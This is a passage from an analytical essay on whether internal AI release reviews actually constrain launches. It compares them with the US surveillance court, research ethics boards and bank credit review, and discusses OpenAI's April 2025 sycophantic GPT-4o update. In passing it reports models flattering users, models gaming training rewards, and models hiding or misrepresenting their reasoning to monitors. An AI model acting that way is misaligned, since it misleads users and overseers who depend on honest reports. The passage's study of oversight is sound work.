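A refusal rate of 1% could mean that one model in 100 was faulty and the reviewers caught it, or that ten were faulty and the reviewers missed nine. The approval count would be the same in both cases, though the second group of reviewers is much worse at catching faulty models.

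A high refusal rate can mislead too. A committee that refused one model in ten at random would look stricter than most real committees, even though it never assessed the models.

### How pre-screening hides a body's influence

Suppose a company plans 100 releases, and its review body would refuse ten of them as they stand. If the teams fix nine of those ten before submission, the body refuses only one. Its standard has not changed and may be why the teams made the fixes.

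Microsoft says a network of its employees helps product teams prepare for review, often by showing them which tests to run and what to document. The team that developed its Phi small language models tested and fixed the models in repeated rounds, and worked with safety experts to decide when each was safe enough to release. These rounds reduced harmful output from the Phi 3 models by 75% on average.

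A later model in the family, Phi-4, could take audio. In tests, it guessed personal characteristics such as personality or country of origin from a speaker's voice in 27% of cases. An instruction not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. Reviewers who saw only the 0.4% figure would have had much less reason to object than those who saw the 27% figure.

A refusal can also prevent later applications. After Google's committee rejected the credit project, it decided to turn down all creditworthiness deals until it had resolved its concerns about bias, and it explained this policy to the sales team. Salespeople then had little reason to bring similar projects to the committee. One refusal may have stopped many deals but would count only once, and the committee's refusal rate would fall even as its influence grew.

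Fixed rules have a similar effect. Microsoft bars its teams from deploying other companies' AI applications for uses it classes as restricted. A team that knows the rule will drop the idea without asking.

Any company with a perfect approval record can claim that its teams fixed every problem before the review, and the record cannot disprove this even if the review is a rubber stamp. Teams also fix faults for reasons unrelated to the review, such as customer complaints and fear of lawsuits. To credit the review body, we would need evidence that teams changed their models because they expected it to object, such as messages that mention its standards.

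A team can also prepare for a review without making its model any safer, by learning to write a persuasive application or choosing tests that it expects the model to pass. This would lower the refusal rate just as real repairs do.

### The US surveillance court

Critics have also called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp, especially after Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance in June 2013, and the court has had to defend itself. This US court meets in secret to decide whether the government may monitor people it suspects of working for foreign powers. From 1979 to 2012 it approved more than 33,900 applications and denied 11, or about one denial for every 3,000 approvals.

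The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that year. In July, he explained that the usual figures cover only final applications. The government normally sends the court a draft about a week earlier. The court's lawyers question officials about it and may tell them that the judge is unlikely to approve it as written. The government can then change the application, withdraw it or ask for a hearing. An application withdrawn at this stage is not counted as a denial.

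In October, Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters the government submitted between July and September 2013 underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions, not counting trivial corrections such as typing errors. The figure suggests that the court influenced about a quarter of its cases while denying almost none, and that a denial rate can seriously understate how much a review body does.

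The figure has weaknesses as evidence because the court was measuring its own work and covered only three months, when it was under intense public criticism. Judges and officials may have been more careful than usual, although Walton thought the period was typical.

The definition of a change was also broad, covering changes to the information the government provided as well as to the powers it received. An application would count as changed if officials added a better explanation and then got everything they had asked for. The letter does not separate these cases from those in which the court narrowed the surveillance, so the share that was narrowed could be well below a quarter.

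A more serious objection is that the court usually hears only from the government and depends on it for the facts, so judges can question an application closely and still miss what the government has left out. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court had approved the first application and all three renewals.

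AI review bodies have the same weakness when they rely on test reports written by colleagues who want to launch the model. They are also less independent than the court, whose judges do not work for the agencies that apply to them. AI reviewers usually have the same employer as the product team and may own shares whose value depends on the product's success.

A count like Walton's would still greatly improve on the totals AI companies publish. Microsoft could report how many of its 450 sensitive cases led to a change in the product, how many teams withdrew, and how many changes limited what customers could do. To avoid the problem with Walton's definition, Microsoft would need to save each team's plan on the day of submission and compare it with the released product.

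## Objections from inside the companies

A count of approvals doesn't distinguish a release that everyone supported from one that several people opposed. A recorded objection is more informative, because the company's answer to it shows what kind of evidence could have changed the decision. These objections rarely become public. The best-documented case is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although some of its own testers had doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

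### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

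OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

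OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this model "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because trial users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

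#### What the testers had said

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a more specific complaint in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

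Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack was never included in the formal test results. The people who approved the launch may then have seen a vague remark about tone even though their colleagues had already identified the fault. The dates of the messages and a list of who read them would show whether this happened.

The two accounts also differ on why the numbers were attractive. OpenAI cites positive signals from users, while four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the new version were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI treats daily use as a sign that people find the product useful, but it is also good for business.

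OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers or any internal doubts. The company disclosed the doubts only in its second post, later that week, after the update had failed publicly. If users had liked the update, outsiders would probably have had no reason to think that anyone had opposed it.

The testers were right this time, but that doesn't prove OpenAI should always follow their impressions. If they had also thought most earlier updates felt off, and those updates had caused no trouble, launching would have been reasonable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not say how often testers had expressed similar doubts.

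A bad result in the A/B test might well have stopped the launch, so the review was not strictly a rubber stamp. But the reviewers gave much more weight to measurements than to judgement, which is a serious weakness when a model has a fault that nobody has built a test for.

The reversal was also incomplete. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to its late-March version, which Sam Altman's comments implied was too sycophantic as well. The company did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

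#### Whether behaviour can now block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

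Some of OpenAI's later decisions fit this promise, including the blocking alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and the refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on tests, so its refusal doesn't show whether testers' impressions alone could stop a launch. Better evidence would be a model that OpenAI held back because testers disliked it, even though its scores were good and users wanted it.

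In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told OpenAI staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal did not break the new rule, but a tester who objected to a popular update that autumn would have been arguing against a company target.

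### Staff doubts about unreleased models, November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

The sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Models trained with rewards get better at cheating to obtain them, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could solve these problems. Others wanted the companies to use future frontier models only internally, or to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put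 profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", citing its delay of pre-training. Anthropic's first point is a good objection to keeping models internal, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. But neither company said in its reply whether staff had objected to a particular release or what happened if they had.

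Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but that number doesn't show what share of the staff agree with them. Mills does not say how many worked at each company, and some who described the debates were outsiders. The most alarmed employees may also have been the most willing to talk. Readers can't tell which sources had seen test results and which had heard about them from colleagues. Sources who might lose their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous, but anonymity makes their claims harder to check.

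Some of their claims have support from named sources. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Six days after the Axios story, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused some general releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. These statements make it credible that the companies were struggling to make new models safe enough to release. The fear that executives will ignore the danger is a prediction, and the pauses are some evidence against it.

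The story also doesn't report that either company had submitted these models for release, so it doesn't describe a review body overruling anyone. If the companies decide to keep the models internal, staff objections may have stopped a release without any formal refusal.

### What happens to workers who object

Research on technology workers helps explain why objections so rarely appear in formal records. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore have missed some of the people with the most to fear from speaking.

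The interviewees found it hard to hold up a launch. A former engineer said no vice president wanted to defend a team that got in the way of someone else's product. Product teams often asked for ethics advice only after training a model, when changes were hard to make before the deadline. Managers also wanted numbers. One intern's job was to find proof that a harmful feature would cost the company more than restricting it would, and he never saw any that was concrete enough. OpenAI's testers had a similar disadvantage, because they had an impression to set against the launch supporters' data.

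Workers often disguise their objections. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product instead. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) describe a researcher who worried that a system for identifying faces would enable surveillance. He argued that the team was understaffed and persuaded managers to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. His ethical concern changed the product, but the company's files might list only staffing as the reason.

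Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited people through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup. People with concerns chose to take part, so the study can't show how common those concerns are, but it gives detailed accounts of what followed.

Managers usually welcomed an objection that served their own interests. When an engineer reported a possible error in the simulation of a construction crane, his company investigated at once because several crane accidents had already made everyone nervous. The same engineer also had to write software that rounded map coordinates in a way that would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested marking borderline cases for a further check, but the client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

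Refusing sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Other engineers avoided confrontation, so their employers would have had no record of an objection. One only pretended to complete a task, and another deliberately built a poor system for getting past spam filters.

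People who spoke up described anxiety and depression, and a director told one of them that his career in the aid sector was more or less over. Workers whose visas depend on their jobs may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't quickly find another. Savings or supportive parents made it easier to object. A company may therefore not hear about a fault if the person who noticed it can't afford to lose their job.

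Well-known departures may discourage others from objecting. Several people interviewed by Ali and colleagues mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired her while she was trying to publish a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models.

#### How often workers feel heard

Results from larger surveys are more mixed. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software workers in several countries, recruited through a website that pays research participants. Of the 123 who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, about 61% felt that the company valued their opinions on such problems, and a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Among those who answered a question about raising concerns with senior colleagues, 27% said that doing so rarely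 or never influenced the final product, so most thought it had some effect at least occasionally.

Women and Black respondents were more likely to feel heard. This seems to conflict with the interviews by Ali and colleagues, in which many participants said people from marginalised groups faced greater risks when they objected. The difference could come from national working cultures as much as from race or gender, because the survey's two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from the Global South.

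For *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Of these, 81% said the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products at least a fair amount. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports from the same survey that more than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that monitors citizens. Some of them might object before building it, but many people who regret their work evidently still do it.

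In small start-ups, 38% of employees thought their product was harming society, compared with 11% in large companies. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may take more risks, or that people at large companies may be more cautious about admitting harm. If caution explains the gap, a lack of objections from staff is especially weak evidence of safety at a large developer. But these surveys cover software workers in general, and people who test frontier models may find it easier to object because raising problems is part of their job.

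### Reading a unanimous approval

A unanimous approval may mean that everyone examined the evidence and was satisfied, or that the team settled a disagreement before the meeting by fixing a fault that a reviewer had pointed out. In the second case the review worked, and earlier drafts of the release plan should show the change.

Reviewers may also have kept their doubts to themselves. Suppose each of a committee's seven members independently has a 20% chance of seriously doubting that a model is safe. If they always voice their doubts, the committee will be unanimous in 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of its decisions. If each doubtful member speaks up only a quarter of the time, each member's chance of objecting falls to 5%, and the committee will be unanimous in 0.95⁷, or about 70%, even though its members have just as many doubts. Real committees would agree more often than this because their members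 read the same reports and tend to worry about the same things.

Meeting minutes don't show doubts that reviewers kept to themselves. A company could ask each reviewer for a written opinion before the meeting, so that nobody has to contradict the chair or a friend in person. This matters because some engineers told Widder and colleagues that a friendly boss made it harder to raise concerns. Confidential interviews after the meeting could also help, especially with reviewers whom the company's leaders appoint and can replace.

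In other cases, a reviewer objects aloud or in a chat channel, but the minutes omit the objection. Comparing the minutes with messages from the same week would reveal this. Committees can also be unanimous in refusing a project, as Google's was when it voted against the credit-scoring project, so unanimity alone is not a sign of a weak review.

Frequent dissent does not prove that a review works, because a company can let people object freely and still launch every model on schedule. How the company responds to objections is better evidence than the number of dissenting votes.

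### What to write down about an objection

A useful record contains the objection, the evidence for it, the company's answer and the name of whoever overrode the objection. The objector should write down the objection before the decision, because someone else summarizing it can turn "this model flatters people" into "some concerns about tone".

For GPT-4o, the evidence could have been a few conversations that troubled the testers. These would have helped the people deciding on the launch judge a complaint that had no score attached, and would have let OpenAI check later whether the testers had noticed the same fault that users complained about.

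A company's answer to an internal objection has to address that objection. When testers complained that a model was flattering, OpenAI answered that trial users liked it. This was a poor reply, because people may like a model for flattering them. A written exchange might have exposed this problem before launch, because the testers could have replied that they would expect users to like a flattering model.

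Naming the person who overrides an objection makes someone responsible for the answer. In its account of the launch, OpenAI writes "we decided", which could refer to a product manager, a committee or Altman. The person who overrides an objection should also write down what result would change their mind, and check for it after launch.

Companies have a reason not to record internal objections, because a written warning can hurt them in court. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths that families blamed on ChatGPT. Lawyers might advise staff to raise concerns by telephone, which would protect the company but make its review much harder to check. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to record every serious objection to a major release, so that a missing record would count against them.

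## What studies of research ethics boards found

Research ethics boards review studies on human subjects before the studies begin. They seldom refuse one permanently, so counting only their final decisions could make the reviews look like a formality. But outsiders know much more about these boards than about AI review bodies. Researchers have recorded their meetings and counted the changes they request, and US government investigators once sent three boards a plan for a fake, dangerous study.

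### How a board examines a study

In the US, research ethics boards are called institutional review boards. A researcher sends the board a detailed plan of the study, called a protocol, and the consent form that participants will sign. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists what a board must find before it approves a study. The researchers must have minimised the risks to participants, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of what the study might reveal. Participants must give informed consent, and the plan must protect their privacy.

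Trials of experimental drugs and devices cannot legally begin until a board approves them. The board must review each study again at least once a year. It must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and none may have a conflict of interest in the project.

Boards work differently within these rules. In an older survey of US boards described by the National Academies, half assigned each proposal to particular members for close review. Half took formal votes, two-thirds accepted a majority decision, and a quarter required everyone to agree. Only half let researchers appeal.

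The survey also found that boards modified 50% of projects or asked for more information about them, so at most about half could have been approved at first review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe rejection as rare and list "return with comments" as a normal result. Research ethics committees in the UK can similarly give a provisional opinion, which means the researchers must answer some questions before the committee decides.

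A final approval rate doesn't show how many studies were approved only after changes. A board that approved 98 of 100 studies might have required changes to eight of them or to 90. Requiring changes to 90 influences far more studies, but it may not protect participants any better, because that depends on what the board asked researchers to change. Abbott and Grady (2011) conducted the first systematic review of research on US boards, *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, and called evaluating the boards essential but difficult.

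### What boards discuss

*How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) examined whether board members at ten leading academic medical centres discussed the approval criteria in the Common Rule, the federal policy they are supposed to apply. Between November 2006 and July 2009, the researchers recorded and transcribed 20 meetings, which included 104 reviews of new or resubmitted studies.

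The researchers read each application and noted which criteria were relevant to the proposed study but not adequately covered. Then they checked whether the board had raised those criteria at the meeting. They would therefore not count it as a failure if a board skipped a subject that the application had already dealt with properly.

| Criterion | Reviews counted | Reviews that did not mention it |
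|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| Protection of vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |

The boards questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes to them in 92 of the 104 reviews, so they were clearly doing more than approving whatever they received. But in more than half of the cases where they needed to compare risks with benefits, nobody mentioned that comparison. It is the criterion closest to the central question in an AI release review, which is whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable.

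Members may have compared the risks and benefits privately and seen nothing to discuss. Staff may also have dealt with some criteria before the meeting. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz said a board could reasonably leave a subject such as privacy to staff with a careful checklist, as long as it had a policy for doing so. That would give members more time for questions about safety. He was impressed by how thoughtful and serious the discussions were, but thought they didn't always cover everything.

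On the other hand, these boards were at leading medical centres, and their members knew researchers were recording them. A typical board that isn't being recorded may well leave out more.

Critics have sometimes made the results sound worse than they were. Boards discussed the protection of vulnerable people in 48 of the 55 reviews that called for it, but *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which cites the study as evidence that the whole system is deeply flawed, lists it among the subjects that boards rarely discussed. The evidence of neglect is much stronger for comparing risks with benefits, monitoring safety data and selecting participants fairly.

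### Who speaks at the meetings

A board with many members may still depend on two or three of them. Earlier evidence that the chair and the reviewers assigned to a study contributed the most was only anecdotal. In *The silent majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) used recordings from major academic medical centres to study how often the other members spoke. They argue that if these members rarely speak, it is difficult to claim that they play an important part in the board's deliberations.

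Related research found that community members spoke less than other members when both served as reviewers. Community members are supposed to bring an outsider's view, so a board loses much of that benefit if they stay quiet.

Silence is hard to interpret, however. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* attributes the dominance of a few voices to authority, expertise or personality, but notes that a discussion may be short simply because the study is straightforward. It suggests looking for people or viewpoints missing from many discussions, and regularly asking members whether they feel heard. This would work better than a minimum number of speakers, which members could meet by making pointless remarks.

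Rank can also discourage people from speaking. In an interview quoted in *From anonymity to “open doors”*, a board member recalled a scientist who had recently joined and was appalled by a colleague's badly planned study. He was unwilling to suggest improvements to the colleague outside the meeting, and the board "just kind of limped along with it".

### The fake medical device

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO tested whether a board would catch a dangerous study, which recordings of board discussions don't show. It invented a review board, a medical device company and a device for the test.

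Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a fake ethics board with made-up officials, a website and a mailbox for an address. They advertised its services with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company asked the board to approve an extra clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies made enquiries. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees US boards, registered the fake board through an online form.

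The investigators then named this board as the reviewer for their fake company and applied to HHS for an assurance, a declaration that an organisation will follow the rules on human subjects. HHS approved the assurance, which allowed the company to apply for federal research money. Kutz reports that three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and that the department did not check whether the information in them was true.

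For the main test, the investigators sent a study of their device to three real boards. All three were independent, meaning they did not belong to the organisation whose research they reviewed. GAO chose them because they asked for less initial paperwork than other boards.

The device was meant to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the government's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators, who had no expertise in the subject, put the study together from information on the internet and left parts of it vague. They forged a medical licence and a CV for the researcher, and claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale.

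#### One approval and two rejections

One board approved the study unanimously, and its minutes called the device "probably very safe". The board accepted the claim about FDA clearance as proof that the device needed no further risk assessment, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. The protocol mentioned animal tests, but the board did not ask for the results. It asked only for minor edits, such as simplifying the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level, and voted after the investigators had rewritten the form, again with information from the internet.

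The other two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One wanted to see the results of the animal tests, and its manager later said she had worried that the device could cause infection or even sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. One of its members told GAO that nothing in the protocol showed the device was safe to implant, and that he had never seen a riskier proposal while on the board. He said the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

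ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identifies the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Coast had an ordinary, even impressive, record. HHS listed it in more than 70 assurances for real researchers, and it had approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies. It advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality.

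Coast said it had been mistaken despite the best intentions and was reforming its reviews. In April 2009 it announced it would close once other boards took over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

#### What the test can prove

Coast may not have been a rubber stamp in the strict sense used here. It asked for a change, and it might have rejected the study if the investigators hadn't claimed that the FDA had cleared the device. But it missed a danger that two other boards noticed in the same study. That comparison is the main strength of the test, because it shows that the file gave a careful reader reason to worry.

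Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, and GAO had picked boards that required little initial paperwork. The investigators also communicated only by email and fax, which made their ignorance easier to hide. The two boards that rejected the study found gaps in its evidence, but even they did not question the forged CV or licence.

GAO withdrew the study from both boards before they did further work on it. A board that reports only its final decisions could record a case like this as a withdrawal, even though its questions stopped the study.

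### Whether anyone measures how well boards work

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that HHS oversees about 2,300 US boards but inspects few of them. One HHS agency aims to carry out only three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA, which is also part of HHS, inspects boards too.

More inspections might not solve the problem, because checking whether a board followed the rules may not show whether it protected anyone. GAO concluded that the FDA and the HHS office for human research had not assessed how effective boards are, according to a passage quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*. JD Supra reports that one of GAO's four recommendations was to examine ways of measuring how well boards protect people and to adopt them where appropriate.

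It is difficult to measure how well a board protects people because nobody can see the injuries it prevented. A board that reviews cancer trials will probably see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, however good its work is. A board that made researchers abandon the most dangerous studies would have no injuries from those studies to report. AI developers have the same difficulty in showing that a release review prevented harm. Ethics boards still have this problem after operating under federal rules since the 1970s, so AI companies are unlikely to solve it quickly just by publishing more figures.

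### Stanford's review of AI research

Under US rules, ethics boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Many boards also decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects. Stanford University therefore set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider harm to society. A large AI institute at Stanford agreed not to release grant money until researchers had completed the panel's review.

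Applicants must write a short statement describing their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about those risks. The institute first chooses, based on merit, the projects it wants to fund. At least two members of the panel then read each one and score their concern from one to five. The panel discusses the most worrying projects and decides which researchers must respond to its comments before it will recommend funding.

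Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, report what happened to the first 41 proposals.

| Type of grant | Supported at first review | Supported after researchers responded | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grants | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Seed grants | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| All grants | 25 (61%) | 16 (39%) | 0 |

The panel eventually supported every proposal, but it required researchers to respond to its concerns in 39% of cases. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, it also raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. These 26 included 18 of the 25 seed projects that it supported without requiring a response, so many teams could choose whether to follow its advice.

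#### What researchers promised

One team planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the research to justify replacing teachers, and whether the system would learn to concentrate on students who were already likely to stay. The researchers promised to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room. They also promised to test it with diverse groups and work with experts on fairness in education. The first promise limits the design, and an outsider could check whether the team kept it.

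The panel got less from the applicants for a project on measuring stress at work. They recognised that oppressive employers or governments could misuse the technology, but their statement named no specific protection. After a meeting, they explained how they would keep the data safe, but not what would happen once companies sold the technology. They then promised to describe the technology's privacy protections in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although such descriptions would do little to stop an employer from spying on staff.

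#### What researchers thought of it

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects. Of the 23 who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, including 67% of those the panel had asked to respond to it. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if the university required it.

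The interviews suggested a smaller effect. Four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete part of their research that had changed. One of these four reported a large change and said the panel's strong reaction might lead the team to rebuild the whole project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five saw no effect on their design, and one had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

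These are the researchers' own impressions, and nobody recorded their plans and attitudes before the review. A few had chosen this grant programme because of the ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. A third of the lead researchers did not answer the survey.

The interviews contain direct evidence of pre-screening, which is normally hard to observe. One engineer said a team planned to spend two hours thinking of harmful uses for its technology because it knew the panel would read the proposal and did not want to be "embarrassed" by missing something obvious. Reputation may have mattered as much as ethics, since 73% of those surveyed thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely.

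### Whether the changes protect anyone

The best defence of a review body that rarely refuses is often that it frequently asks for changes, but those changes might only concern paperwork. Coast, for example, asked for a more readable consent form and then approved a dangerous study. Counting that case as an approval after changes would make the board's review look effective.

The recorded meetings partly support this worry. Boards almost always discussed consent, which comes with a document that members can edit, but often didn't discuss how the risks compared with the benefits, which requires a difficult judgement. The pattern may be old. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report which found that some boards spent only a minute or two on a review and often concentrated on the consent form.

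Boards given identical protocols also sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions, according to *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, which reviewed 52 studies. When two boards demand opposite changes, at least one of the demands probably adds little protection. The paper also found that waiting for approval had delayed some projects, so unnecessary requests can delay research.

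However, changing the wording of a consent form can protect people when it tells them something that could affect their decision. In 2002, a man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the ethics board had not made sure that participants knew about the risks when the trial began. If the board had insisted on a clearer warning, he might have declined to take part or recognised the danger sooner.

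Boards also request changes that go beyond paperwork. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* says that boards often ask for changes to a study's design, and criticizes this as outside their proper role.

A request for a document can be the most protective thing a board does, even though it may look like bureaucracy in a list of requested changes. In the fake study, Coast's request improved a form, but the other board asked for the animal test results, which exposed the lack of any evidence of safety and showed that the study should not go ahead.

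The objection is therefore right about counts of changes but too broad as a criticism of boards. Judging a board's effect requires reading each request to see whether it changed what would happen to participants, what they knew when they agreed, or what the board knew about the danger. The same applies to AI launch reviews, where asking a team to reword its system card usually achieves little, but asking for a missing test result could stop a launch.

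### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The clearest difference between research ethics boards and AI launch reviews is their legal position. A researcher who wants to test an experimental drug on people needs an ethics board's approval, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice that the chief executive can reject. Stanford's panel is closer to the AI reviews, because the institute kept the final decision on funding. Federal rules also set requirements for who sits on an ethics board and require its minutes to record the votes for and against. AI developers mostly design their own review bodies and can change them.

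Ethics boards also tend to have less at stake in the projects they review. A university can usually do without any one study, while an AI company may depend on its next major model for much of its revenue. But not all boards are outsiders. According to GAO, most US boards are at universities, where members often review their colleagues' research. *Members of the Same Club* describes a junior doctor who served on a board and told the senior doctors in his own department what was wrong with their studies. The board warned him that the department might resent this and said he could step aside, but he carried on. An employee who reviews a new AI model may face similar pressure from senior colleagues.

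Independent boards have a different conflict of interest, because the companies whose studies they review are also their customers. They reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO's 2023 report. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) argued that private equity firms' purchases of boards had made conflicts of interest worse. A company that finds one board too strict can use another for its next study. An AI product team can't choose another review body, so in this one respect a company's internal reviewers are better protected than a commercial ethics board.

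Ethics boards see a study before it starts, when changing the plan may delay it by only a few weeks. AI reviewers often see a model after the company has spent heavily on training it, so accepting a serious objection is much more expensive. Researchers' willingness to make the changes a board requests is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would do the same.

AI reviewers have some advantages over ethics boards. They handle few major models, so they can spend weeks on each. They also have access to the model itself, so they can have someone else repeat a developer's test if they doubt the result, whereas an ethics board that doubts a claim about animal tests can only ask the applicant for the results.

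## What studies of bank credit approval found

Reviews are easier to evaluate at banks than at ethics boards, which cannot count the injuries they prevented. Banks can count the borrowers who stop paying, and they make thousands of similar loans under written rules, so researchers can compare loans that a second person reviewed with similar loans that nobody else checked. At one bank, review reduced defaults by more than half, even though the reviewers approved about 80% of the applications they saw.

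### How a loan gets approved

A loan officer meets the customer, collects details such as income and debts, and proposes a loan. Banks often pay loan officers partly by how much they lend, which encourages them to overlook risks. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a lender that switched officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. After the switch, officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate was 28% higher.

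Many banks require a second opinion on riskier loans. It may come from a risk manager, whose job is to limit losses, or from a credit committee that includes the loan officer's boss. AI developers similarly divide the work between product teams and review bodies.

A second opinion doesn't necessarily help. People may put less effort into their work if they feel controlled, and statistical models often predict better than experts.

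### Berg's study of risk managers

In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) tested whether risk managers at a major European bank make a difference. Berg's 2014 working paper describes 76,372 mortgage applications from February 2008 to September 2011.

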